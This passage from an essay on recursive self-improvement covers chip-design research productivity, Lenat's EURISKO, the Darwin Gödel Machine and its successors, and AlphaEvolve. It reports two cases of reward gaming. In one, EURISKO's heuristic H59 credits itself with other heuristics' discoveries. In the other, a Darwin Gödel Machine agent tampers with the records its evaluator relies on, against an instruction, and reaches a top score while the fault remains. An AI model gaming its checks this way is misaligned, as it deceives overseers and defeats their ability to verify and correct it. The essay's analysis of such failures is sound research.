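Designers who don't have to draw the adder can spend their time deciding how many instructions the processor should handle at once, or how much fast memory it should have. They can also change a few lines of code and try again, whereas revising a drawn circuit would have taken weeks. In Yudkowsky's scheme, all this belongs to the levels below the mind's own algorithms. But the synthesis program does mental work that designers used to do, and it has become faster and better at it.

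The improvement doesn't necessarily compound. Suppose that choosing gates used to take 90% of a designer's time and that synthesis reduces this to zero. The designer gets ten times as much done. But then making the synthesis program a thousand times faster would add nothing, because the designer's time now goes into deciding what the chip should do. The next large gain has to come from automating some of that remaining work, which a faster synthesis program wouldn't help anyone do.

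Checking the design also limits the gain. A commenter on *Sustained Strong Recursion* pointed out that testing every input to a circuit with 128 input bits would take 2¹²⁸ trials, or about 3 × 10³⁸. No foreseeable increase in computing speed would make that possible, so engineers still have to judge which cases to simulate and find ways to reason about the rest.

Yudkowsky used the computer mouse to make the same point on a smaller scale. When Hanson first suggested that Engelbart might have taken over the world with self-improving tools, Yudkowsky's reaction was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" He took the idea more seriously after reading Engelbart's plans to use computers to make people more intelligent. Cutting and pasting text is easier than retyping a page, but most of the work of writing is coming up with good sentences and arguments, and a mouse doesn't help with that. If Engelbart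 overestimated tenfold the share of the work spent struggling with a typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% would be only 2%.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of the 1950s, even at creating better computer tools. For chip design that figure would be far too low, as nobody could draw two billion transistors by hand. But Yudkowsky's answer, as Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint it, doesn't depend on the figure, because he was asking whether the first gain leads to further ones. A 50% boost that leads to another 10% and then another 1% is very useful, but the gains soon run out. He also noted that Engelbart's group depended on the outside world for nearly all of its technology. If a group produces only 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up the total by only 0.5%.

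That second argument works against claims about a small team, but much less well against Tyler's claim, which was about civilization as a whole. Civilization produces all of its own technology, so none of the gain goes to outsiders. To judge Tyler's version, we need to know how much research the whole industry had to do for each improvement in its chips.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, measured as the percentage improvement per researcher. Chip density kept doubling on schedule, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by the same factor.

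An 18-fold increase over about 25 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 12% more researchers than the one before. If the industry had kept its early-1970s workforce, and if results are proportional to the number of researchers, progress would have continued but become slower and slower, and a doubling that takes two years would instead take about 36 years.

These researchers had better computers and design software every year, along with everything else the economy had learned to make. The figures therefore already include the benefits Tyler described, which were not large enough to offset the increasing difficulty. People and tools together did become far more capable, as he said, but they kept Moore's Law exponential only because the number of people grew too. Some of the computing also replaced people. *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings* (Krishnapura,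 Nallapa and colleagues, 2009) lists reduced headcount among the pressures that led Intel's design teams to automate more of their work.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether "harder" is the right word. After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add another 30 million times the original density. Unsurprisingly, this takes more researchers than the first doubling did, but each researcher was adding vastly more transistors. Yudkowsky likewise stressed that computing power had grown much faster than Intel's research investment, and quoted the researcher Carl Shulman's remark that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

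Both descriptions are accurate, but percentage growth is the right measure for deciding whether the loop could sustain exponential progress without more people, and by that measure it could not.

The cause of the decline is less certain. Yudkowsky suspected that in many sciences, social factors reduce the average researcher's contribution about as fast as new researchers join, though he acknowledged that earlier science may have been easier. He also wondered whether Intel had adjusted its research budget to keep to the schedule its customers expected. If so, the steady pace of Moore's Law partly reflects a business plan and is weaker evidence of how difficult the research was at any given time.

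The same figures can be applied to Yudkowsky's uploads. Each doubling makes them twice as fast, while the next doubling takes about 12% more work, so it takes 1.12/2 = 0.56 times as long as the one before. Starting from 18 months, the total is

18 + 10.1 + 5.6 + … = 18 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 41 months,

compared with 36 if the work never got harder. To prevent the runaway, each doubling would have to make the next one at least twice as much work, and the historical increase is nowhere near that. This calculation treats a researcher who thinks twice as fast as equal to two researchers, which may be too cautious, since many discoveries have to come one after another. It also assumes that the factory speeds up along with the researchers. If each new generation of chips still takes a year to manufacture, the series can't converge, however fast the engineers become.

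## EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules

Unlike the uploads in Yudkowsky's example, which think faster but no better, EURISKO was meant to find better ways of making discoveries. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived the program in 1976 and developed it at Stanford.

EURISKO's predecessor, AM, explored mathematics using 243 human-written rules of thumb, or heuristics. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, describes one for functions that take two inputs of the same kind, which is to use the same input twice. This turns addition into doubling, multiplication into squaring, and compilation into the self-compilation described earlier. But AM's heuristics never changed, and as the program moved beyond set theory, where it had started, they became worse at steering it away from useless ideas, such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that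 a program of this kind also had to discover new heuristics.

### Heuristics that edit heuristics

EURISKO stores each concept as a record with labelled slots. In *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), the record for an energy gun in a war game has slots for its weapon type, damage and chance of hitting a target. A heuristic has the same kind of record, with slots for when it applies, what actions to take and statistics on its past use. Any heuristic that edits concepts can therefore edit heuristics, including itself.

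Each record also has a worth, a number from 0 to 1,000. EURISKO raises it when a concept leads to useful results and lowers it when the concept wastes processor time. Other things being equal, EURISKO gives preference to heuristics with a higher worth, and it deletes or archives some that do badly.

Lenat follows one heuristic, R26, through a complete revision. R26 compares two slots that hold the same kind of entry. If the slot that usually matters less has the more interesting contents, R26 creates a new concept with those contents in the more important slot. For example, some whole numbers above 1 are the product of two smaller whole numbers, and others are not. If the ones that are not look more interesting, R26 recommends a new concept, prime numbers, with them as its examples.

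R26 suggested so many possibilities that it used a great deal of processor time. EURISKO eventually applied R26 to R26 itself. One of the rule's slots held a quick test of its relevance, and another held conditions about the time available. Time is usually the less interesting consideration, but it was important for R26, so EURISKO created a second version, R26′, whose relevance test also required plenty of free processor time. The new version's worth rose while the original's fell, and EURISKO archived the original.

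EURISKO also learned from bad edits. It once changed an AND to an OR in a heuristic's conditions to make the heuristic more general. The new version passed its first test more often but was useful no more often than the original, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the change. It eventually kept two of them, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

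Both edits changed a rule's conditions, which was typical. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (1982) that most successful new heuristics came from changes to conditions, and very few from changes to actions. This suggests that EURISKO was mostly learning when to use the methods it already had.

### The Traveller tournaments

Lenat tried EURISKO on Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules fill about 200 pages, and the outcome of a battle depends mainly on how the fleets are designed. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then designed new fleets and simulated battles between them.

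After each battle, EURISKO compared the two fleets and wrote several rules that would each have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, then simulated battles between them.

One of EURISKO's older heuristics was to investigate extreme cases, and the program used it heavily to try out very slow or very agile ships. The battles then led to a more specific rule, that the best value for almost every feature of a ship or fleet is near, but not at, an extreme. Lenat describes this as a new rule, so it added to the older heuristic rather than replacing it. The resulting fleet had 96 ships out of a permitted 100, and most were heavily armoured and almost as slow as the rules allowed.

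In July 1981 this fleet won the national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. Opponents typically brought about twenty big ships. In the first exchange of fire they would sink 15 of EURISKO's ships and lose 5 of their own, which left EURISKO with 81 ships against 15. After four more exchanges the opponent had no ships left. The organizers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships.

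Many of EURISKO's ideas exploited quirks in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that such loopholes might be of little use in real naval design. He thought EURISKO's lack of common sense helped it, since most human players followed principles that hold in real life.

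Lenat also did a large part of the work. EURISKO ran overnight on one or more Xerox workstations, and every morning he deleted heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and thought neither could have won alone. The program produced all the unusual designs, but it sometimes underrated them. According to Lenat and colleagues, a tiny lifeboat once survived the destruction of its fleet because nothing could hit it. EURISKO underrated this result, so Lenat made sure the tournament fleet included such a ship.

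A smaller tournament in February 1982 is better evidence of self-improvement. The organizers announced a dozen rule changes only a couple of days before it began. EURISKO had needed about a month of nightly runs to develop its first fleet, but its general rules about fleets still applied, so it designed a new one in two days and won. What it had learned earlier sped up the new design, although Lenat also knew much more by then about what a winning fleet looked like.

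### Circuit design

Lenat also worked with William Sutherland and the Stanford engineer James Gibbons on a new kind of chip with several stacked layers of transistors. Few people had experience designing such chips. EURISKO represented a circuit as a block of small tiles made of metal, insulator or various kinds of silicon. When it searched without guidance, it produced a design every 0.9 seconds, but almost none were good. With about a hundred heuristics to guide it, each design took 30 seconds, and six of the first twelve were valuable.

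Lenat and colleagues say heuristics raised the share of valuable designs from one in 10,000 to one in 10. At those rates, finding a valuable design took 2.5 hours without the heuristics (10,000 × 0.9 seconds) and 5 minutes with them (10 × 30 seconds), so they made EURISKO about 30 times as productive. The true factor is uncertain because elsewhere in the article Lenat and colleagues put the unguided rate below one in a billion.

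The six valuable designs came from the heuristic of making things more symmetrical. One result was a compact device that computes two logical functions at once, which Gibbons made in his laboratory in April 1982. He had already invented another of the program's designs. As with Massalin's superoptimizer, the gain came from a better search method. But EURISKO already had the symmetry heuristic from its work in other fields, and Lenat and colleagues do not say whether the program or a person first wrote it.

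### A heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat was excited but could not at first understand why it scored so well. Whenever EURISKO made a conjecture of high worth, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers, so its worth rose with discoveries that other heuristics had made without its help.

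Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent, because heuristics could edit all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguards he might add. He finally made a small part of the code impossible for them to edit, which meant that EURISKO could no longer improve that part either. EURISKO used worth scores to evaluate its heuristics, and the scores failed because the heuristics being evaluated could alter the records. Modern agents that edit themselves face the same danger.

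Another of EURISKO's edits to its own code introduced a bug in its check for the edges of a circuit design. The program then treated the right edge as if it joined the left edge upside down, and reported that a very small device was a memory cell. The device would work only as a Möbius strip, with its ends joined after a twist.

### Why it stalled

Lenat's papers of 1982 and 1983 describe a project that was still making progress, and they don't measure any overall decline, although the usual account is that EURISKO improved itself for a while and then stalled. They do show the program running out of ideas in particular fields. In Traveller, its list of things to try grew so short that EURISKO merged it with the list for other games. In mathematics, 500 hours of running and about a thousand new concepts produced 11 valuable heuristics, or about one every 45 hours. Lenat considered none of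 them a powerful new rule for set theory or number theory. He doesn't report whether heuristics came faster as EURISKO accumulated more of them, so we can't calculate the loop gain from these figures.

Yudkowsky blamed the stall on a lack of insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. EURISKO's attempts to improve its own code fit this explanation. The program found that EQ, a fast test of whether two things are equal, could sometimes replace a slower one called EQUAL. Making this substitution in parts of its own code occasionally helped but more often caused bugs. Its edits to the control code that determined what it would do next always caused bugs.

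Lenat attributed the trouble with the control code to EURISKO's "inadequate mastery of programming, of models of learning, and so on". According to the Alignment Forum's page on EURISKO, he started Cyc, his long project to encode everyday knowledge for computers, in order to supply EURISKO with general knowledge. The Traveller victories fit this explanation less well, because Lenat thought the program's ignorance was an advantage in that game. The explanation is more convincing for programming, where a change that looks reasonable can break the whole program.

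Lenat and John Seely Brown developed another explanation, based on how the programs represented their ideas, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984). Lenat's EURISKO paper gives the details. AM defined each concept with a few lines of LISP, a programming language in which many mathematical ideas are very short. For example, it defined a set of sets as a set whose members are all sets. Changing "set" to "list" gives the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Simple changes to such short definitions often produced something meaningful, so LISP's designers deserved part of the credit for AM's discoveries. As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and fewer of the changes worked.

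Lenat had this problem with heuristics from the start. He first wrote each one as two large blocks of LISP, one for conditions and one for actions, and changes to them almost always produced useless rules. Over several years he divided the blocks among dozens of specialized slots, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and the same kinds of changes began to succeed. EURISKO also added new slots, about one for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat and Brown concluded that finding a suitable representation was as serious an obstacle as getting knowledge from people into the machine.

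This last explanation has the best evidence, because Lenat changed the representation, kept the old editing operations, and got better results. The comparison was informal and took years, so other improvements may have helped. This explanation is also compatible with Yudkowsky's. Lenat may have supplied much of the insight behind EURISKO's successful edits when he designed the slots, and the program would have had less of that insight to use as it moved into subjects he had not designed them for.

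Other researchers disagreed about how well anyone understood these programs. Haase, who rebuilt EURISKO at MIT as CYRANO, wrote in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that Lenat was unusual among AI researchers in going back to explain the problems of an earlier success, AM. But Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, found the program's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance.

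For forty years outsiders could not test EURISKO itself, because Lenat had not released the code. In November 2023, three months after his death, a programmer called White_Flame found AM and EURISKO among Lenat's files in an archive of Stanford's AI laboratory. The GitHub user seveno4 has since posted a copy of EURISKO that runs on a current version of Interlisp, the dialect of LISP that Lenat used.

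The recovered code does not yet change this account. The archive holds Lenat's Stanford files, but the Traveller runs took place on Xerox machines, so the archive may lack some of what EURISKO had learned by then. A rerun would also lack Lenat's morning corrections, which would make it a useful experiment. Someone could leave the program alone for a thousand hours and count how many useful heuristics it finds in the first hundred hours and in the last hundred.

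### Whether it changed its own thinking

EURISKO changed the rules it used to make discoveries, including some of its rules for changing rules, and added to the language it wrote them in. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that earlier improvement loops never changed the designer's thinking.

A defender of the claim could reply that heuristics belong to Yudkowsky's level of metaknowledge, which people have always been able to improve. On this view, EURISKO's equivalent of neural circuitry was its control code, which it never managed to improve. Lenat also did part of the designing, and his brain stayed the same. But knowledge and circuitry are harder to tell apart in a program than in a person, because most of EURISKO's reasoning was in its heuristics.

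The defender could retreat to the claim that no earlier loop kept making its designer better at improving itself. That fits EURISKO, but it doesn't explain why the program stalled. The stall probably had more to do with EURISKO's dependence on Lenat, who had to supply a representation in which small changes made sense and the judgement to throw out bad rules every morning. An AI that could supply both for itself would lack two of the limits that held EURISKO back.

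## A coding agent that edits itself around a fixed model

EURISKO had too little knowledge of programming to edit its own control code safely. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent around a language model, which has a great deal of that knowledge, and let the agent rewrite its own program for 80 rounds.

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine what text the model produces. The rest of the agent, its code, prompts and tools, is the scaffold. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls it the harness and notes that the agent can edit it. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites only its scaffold, a collection of Python files. Its weights stay fixed because training a new model would have taken too much computing power.

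The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a realistic agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on programming tasks instead.

### One round

The process starts with an archive that contains a single simple agent. Each new agent then takes five steps.

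1. The search program picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts about 50 more, and on one of the benchmarks the best agents go on to a further 140.
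5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The first step balances two aims. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

and its chance of selection is proportional to w. A childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. After ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045 and the two are roughly equal. Weak agents therefore keep a chance of becoming parents. This turned out to be useful, because two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents.

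### Results from 2025

The first agent could run commands and view or overwrite files, but only whole files. Zhang and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, except on the Polyglot tasks, where it used o3-mini.

On SWE-bench the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best human-designed open-source agent that the benchmark's organizers had checked solved 51.0% of the same sample. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark. Part of the gain on the 50 tasks probably came from selecting agents that happened to suit them.

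Many of the changes would be familiar to a programmer. The agent added commands that let it view selected lines of a file and replace one piece of text without rewriting the whole file. Later versions made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best one.

The new scaffolds also helped other models, though unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench sample and the evolved one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. But the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Results also varied when agents were moved between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost matching the agent that evolved there, while the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench. In another run, an agent that evolved only on Python exercises did nearly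 as well in other languages as one that evolved on all the languages.

### With the modifying agent fixed

A higher score shows that the agent got better at programming. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it also got better at improving agents by running a version in which the original agent did all the editing. The archive still grew and its agents still improved. They also tried two simpler ways of choosing parents.

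| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full system gained 30 percentage points on SWE-bench and 24 on Polyglot. With the original agent doing the editing, the gains were 19 and 14 points, so roughly 60% of the improvement did not require a better improver. Letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11 and 10 points. With the original agent as editor, gains came early and then tapered off, while the full system kept improving for longer. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would have continued beyond 80 rounds.

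The share of broken agents helps explain the difference. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, against 32.5% when the original agent did all the editing. Agents that were better at programming damaged their own code less often, so more of their attempts produced agents the search could use.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the loop gain. Suppose each point of improvement from the original agent's editing leads to k more points when improved agents take over, each of those leads to k more, and so on. On SWE-bench the total is 19 / (1 − k) = 30, which gives k ≈ 0.37. On Polyglot it is 14 / (1 − k) = 24, which gives k ≈ 0.42. Both are well below 1. However, the estimate treats every percentage point as equally hard to gain, and the Polyglot difference of 10 points is only five tasks.

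The comparison may also overstate the benefit, because the full system cost more than twice as much to run as the version with a fixed modifier, which cost about $10,000. More rounds might have helped the fixed version a little, although its progress had already slowed.

The table also shows that self-editing achieved almost nothing without a good way of choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues wrote the selection method themselves, and the agents could not change it. The agents could not change the diagnosis either, because o1 decided what to improve in every version. They mainly got better at carrying out o1's suggestions.

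### Testing the improver separately

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) argue in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that comparing an evolving modifier with a frozen one does not by itself show that the later modifier is better. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's two runs, the modifiers soon had different agents to work on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a swap test, which gives an earlier and a later modifier the same starting agent and budget, then compares the agents they produce. Of the 26 studies they found that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four made the comparison from identical starting points with equal budgets.

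Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, examined whether agents with higher coding scores had better descendants, as they should if better programmers are reliably better at self-improvement. When the researchers reran the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation between an agent's score and the best score among its descendants was only 0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot. Scores from a few dozen tasks are noisy, which weakens any correlation, but the result still counts against the assumption that a coding benchmark also measures the ability to self-improve.

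A comparison with newer models found a smaller benefit from letting the editing agent itself evolve. In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) had agents revise themselves for ten rounds using records of earlier revisions but no benchmark scores. On 120 SWE-bench tasks, agents running on DeepSeek's models improved from 81.7% to an average of 86.7%, compared with 83.8% when the original agent did all the editing. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the starting score was 75.0%, and agents scored 76.2% when they revised themselves and 74.6% when the original agent did the editing. The differences between the two methods are about two to four tasks.

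The best evidence that an agent can get better at making improvements comes from *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later project that Jenny Zhang also led. Its agents could rewrite the procedure that decides what to change, as well as the code that carries out the change. They practised predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a simulated robot. The team then moved only the modifying part to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and kept that part fixed for 50 rounds.

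Starting from the same simple grader, the original modifier typically made no progress, while the evolved one raised accuracy from 0 to 0.62. This comparison is close to a proper swap test. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine typically produced no improvement in grading, even after people had adapted the system to the two practice tasks.

The simple grader scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the hyperagents' gain came from learning the format. The advantage of earlier practice also shrank in longer runs, in which the modifiers could go on changing. Agents with that practice improved faster at first, but after 200 rounds they had reached 0.64 and agents without it had reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

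### Successors in 2026

Wang and colleagues' Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants have done, which predicts later success better than the parent's own score. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how failures are diagnosed. It shows the modifying agent two attempts at once, either by one agent on different tasks or by two agents on the same task, so that the modifying agent can compare them to look for the cause of a failure.

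The table gives results on samples of SWE-bench Verified. The samples and search budgets differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The fifth column shows the gain as a share of the tasks the starting agent failed, since an agent that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points.

| System | Model attempting the tasks | Start | End | Share of failures removed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
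| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 38% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, rerun | GPT-5 mini | 40.0% | 53.3% | 22% | Wang and colleagues |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5 mini | 40.0% | 56.7% | 28% | Wang and colleagues |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, rerun | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 73.3% | 16% | Liu and colleagues |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% | 32% | Liu and colleagues |
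| SelfSearch | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.7% | 86.7% | 27% | Yang and colleagues |
| SelfSearch | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 76.2% | 5% | Yang and colleagues |

Gains in percentage points have shrunk as the models have improved, mostly because there is less left to gain. On Polyglot, Liu and colleagues' system still went from 50.8% to 93.2% after only 24 edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same model and number of edits. Liu and colleagues' new scaffold also raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that was not used in the search, from 16.7% to 26.7%.

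Much of the progress from one system to the next came from people. Wang and colleagues redesigned how parents are chosen, and Liu and colleagues redesigned the diagnosis. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit either part. Massalin's superoptimizer had also improved through human redesign.

New models made an even larger difference. Yang and colleagues took their starting agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's released code, with some changes. With 2026 models, it solved 75% to 82% of its SWE-bench tasks before editing itself, whereas the original 2025 system needed 80 rounds to get from 20% to 50%. The tasks were not identical and the code changes may have helped, but most of the increase in the starting score probably came from the models.

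Scaffolds still matter. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 50.0% of the tasks with Liu and colleagues' starting scaffold and 66.7% with the scaffold their system had evolved using a different model.

### A higher score with the fault still there

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in its own behaviour. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output without having run the tool. An automatic check scored each new agent on this fault. One lineage reached the maximum score after only two changes, but it still had the fault. The agent had interfered with the records the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Another lineage reduced the fault without interfering with the records but scored lower.

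As with EURISKO's H59, the program could change something that its evaluator depended on. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search uses only the score, so it cannot separate a repair from a change that bypasses the check. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, which made such tricks less common but did not prevent them. They had to inspect the changes to find out what had happened.

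A fixed benchmark can also become too easy. An agent that solves 93% of 60 tasks has about four left, so further improvement will hardly show in its score. Chen, Wang and Qu call improvement against a fixed outside evaluator "bounded self-refinement" and expect it to level off.

Some newer systems use stricter checks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², a system that accepts a change to itself only after a hidden evaluation. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that must not get noticeably worse on either of two sets of tasks, one of which it has not practised on. If a single edit raises the score by more than 0.3, the system waits for a person to review it, because a gain that large may be a sign of cheating.

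Another approach is to let the evaluator improve too. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent but still runs the full Polyglot test afterwards. Without an outside test like this, the reviewer and the agent could converge on the same mistakes. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist interviewed in Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026), considers verification the main gap on the way to autonomous self-improvement.

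### Tools or thinking

Some changes to a scaffold look like new tools. A programmer who switches from retyping whole files to replacing single lines has the same brain as before. The Darwin Gödel Machine's better file editor also worked with other models, much as one worker can use another's tools. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better models can manage with simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks. On this view, the system's intelligence is in its weights, which never changed, so the constant-brains explanation fits it as well as it fits a chip engineer with a new simulator.

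But a scaffold also controls what the model reads, what it remembers, how many solutions it tries and how it chooses between them. A person who learned new ways to do these things would be thinking differently. Yudkowsky's own example of an AI modifying its own mind was a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the hyperagents wrote something similar for themselves. For instance, they recorded which earlier versions had judged papers too harshly and consulted those notes before the next edit. This changed how they improved themselves, although the model's weights stayed the same.

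The second argument is more convincing for memory and for choosing between solutions, and the first is more convincing for the file editor. But even the file editor probably made later edits more reliable, so a change can strengthen the loop whether or not it counts as thinking. The constant-brains explanation therefore doesn't account for the slowdown. Progress more likely slowed because every edit depends mostly on the frozen model, and a better scaffold can improve that model's results only so far.

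A defender of the explanation could argue that only new weights would count as a new brain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training script, but they did not try this. Doing so could improve the underlying model, which limits the Darwin Gödel Machine, but each round would take longer. The 2025 system produced a new agent about every four hours, while training a new model from scratch can take months. Jeff Clune, one of the team, told Schlak in July 2026 that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five.

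## AlphaEvolve and the need for an automatic score

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around its language model but did not change the model. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, has contributed indirectly to the models it runs on. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agent sped up part of the training of Gemini, the family of language models that writes the agent's suggestions.

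### How the search works

A user supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also supplies an evaluator, usually a short Python function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps.

1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
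3. A Gemini model proposes a change to the parent's code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The program and its score go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

AlphaEvolve (2025) used a fast model for most suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, its database kept some variety among programs, and quick tests removed bad ones before the slower tests began. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, the results were clearly worse for the same amount of computation, so building on earlier attempts accounts for much of the benefit.

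For mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve often writes a program that searches for an answer, instead of writing the answer itself. Each search program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. Early programs tend to make large improvements, and later ones tend to make fine adjustments. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) calls this "a new form of recursion", because AlphaEvolve is improving a method of improvement. But each method is specific to one problem or a group of related ones, so it doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at speeding up Gemini.

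### Gains in Google's own AI work

Novikov and colleagues report four results from Google's computing systems.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Baseline | Gain on that part | Gain on the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication in Gemini's training | Rule designed by experts | 23% faster on average | 1% less training time |
| Data-centre scheduling | Rule already in use | Not reported separately | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered |
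| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | Highly optimized human design | Unnecessary bits removed | Not reported |
| Attention calculation in a model running on GPUs | Code already optimized by a compiler | 32% faster | Not reported |

The first result concerns a kernel, a small program that performs one kind of calculation on a chip. To multiply two large matrices, the kernel divides them into tiles that fit in the chip's fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip, so engineers write a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule by timing candidates on real TPUs. The search used half of a collection of matrix shapes, and the researchers kept the other half to test whether the rule worked on other shapes. The search took days, whereas engineers had needed several months for this kind of work.

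The scheduling result came from a formula only a few lines long. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if its processors are idle, and the formula ranks machines to reduce this stranded capacity. The researchers tested it in a simulator on past workloads, and measurements after Google deployed it confirmed the gain. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's post announcing the system, reports that the formula had already been in use for more than a year.

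The TPU result is the weakest of the four. Engineers confirmed that the simpler circuit was correct, but the logic synthesis software found the same simplification independently, so the chip would probably have had it anyway.

AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool in TPU design, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May. The next generation of TPUs includes a circuit it proposed, which Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, described as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The update gives no figure for how much the circuit helps. It reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing fast memory, which had previously taken people months, and that the company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's software had probably been optimized less than Gemini's.

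The update also credits AlphaEvolve with compiler optimizations that made software nearly 9% smaller. This figure probably comes from Magellan, the compiler project described earlier, which uses AlphaEvolve. Chen and colleagues report that Magellan shrank more than ten of Google's programs by an average of 8.79%. A neural network that Google already used for the same decisions achieved 8.52%, so Magellan improved on it by only about 0.3 percentage points.

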